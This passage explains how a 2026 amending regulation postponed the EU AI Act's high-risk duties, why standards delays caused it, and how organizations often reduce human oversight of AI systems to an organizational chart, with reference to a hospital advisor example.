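None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, postponed both articles. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Systems already in use by then will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. The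 amendment also softened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organizations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for companies to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished.

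There is therefore no experience yet of how well these duties work. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Johannes Walter of the German economic research centre ZEW warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Some organizations may not arrange oversight at all. IAPP reports that when teams have to document who oversees a system, they point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. The hospital's chart would show that the director is above the informatics head, but not which of them can change the advisor's instructions.
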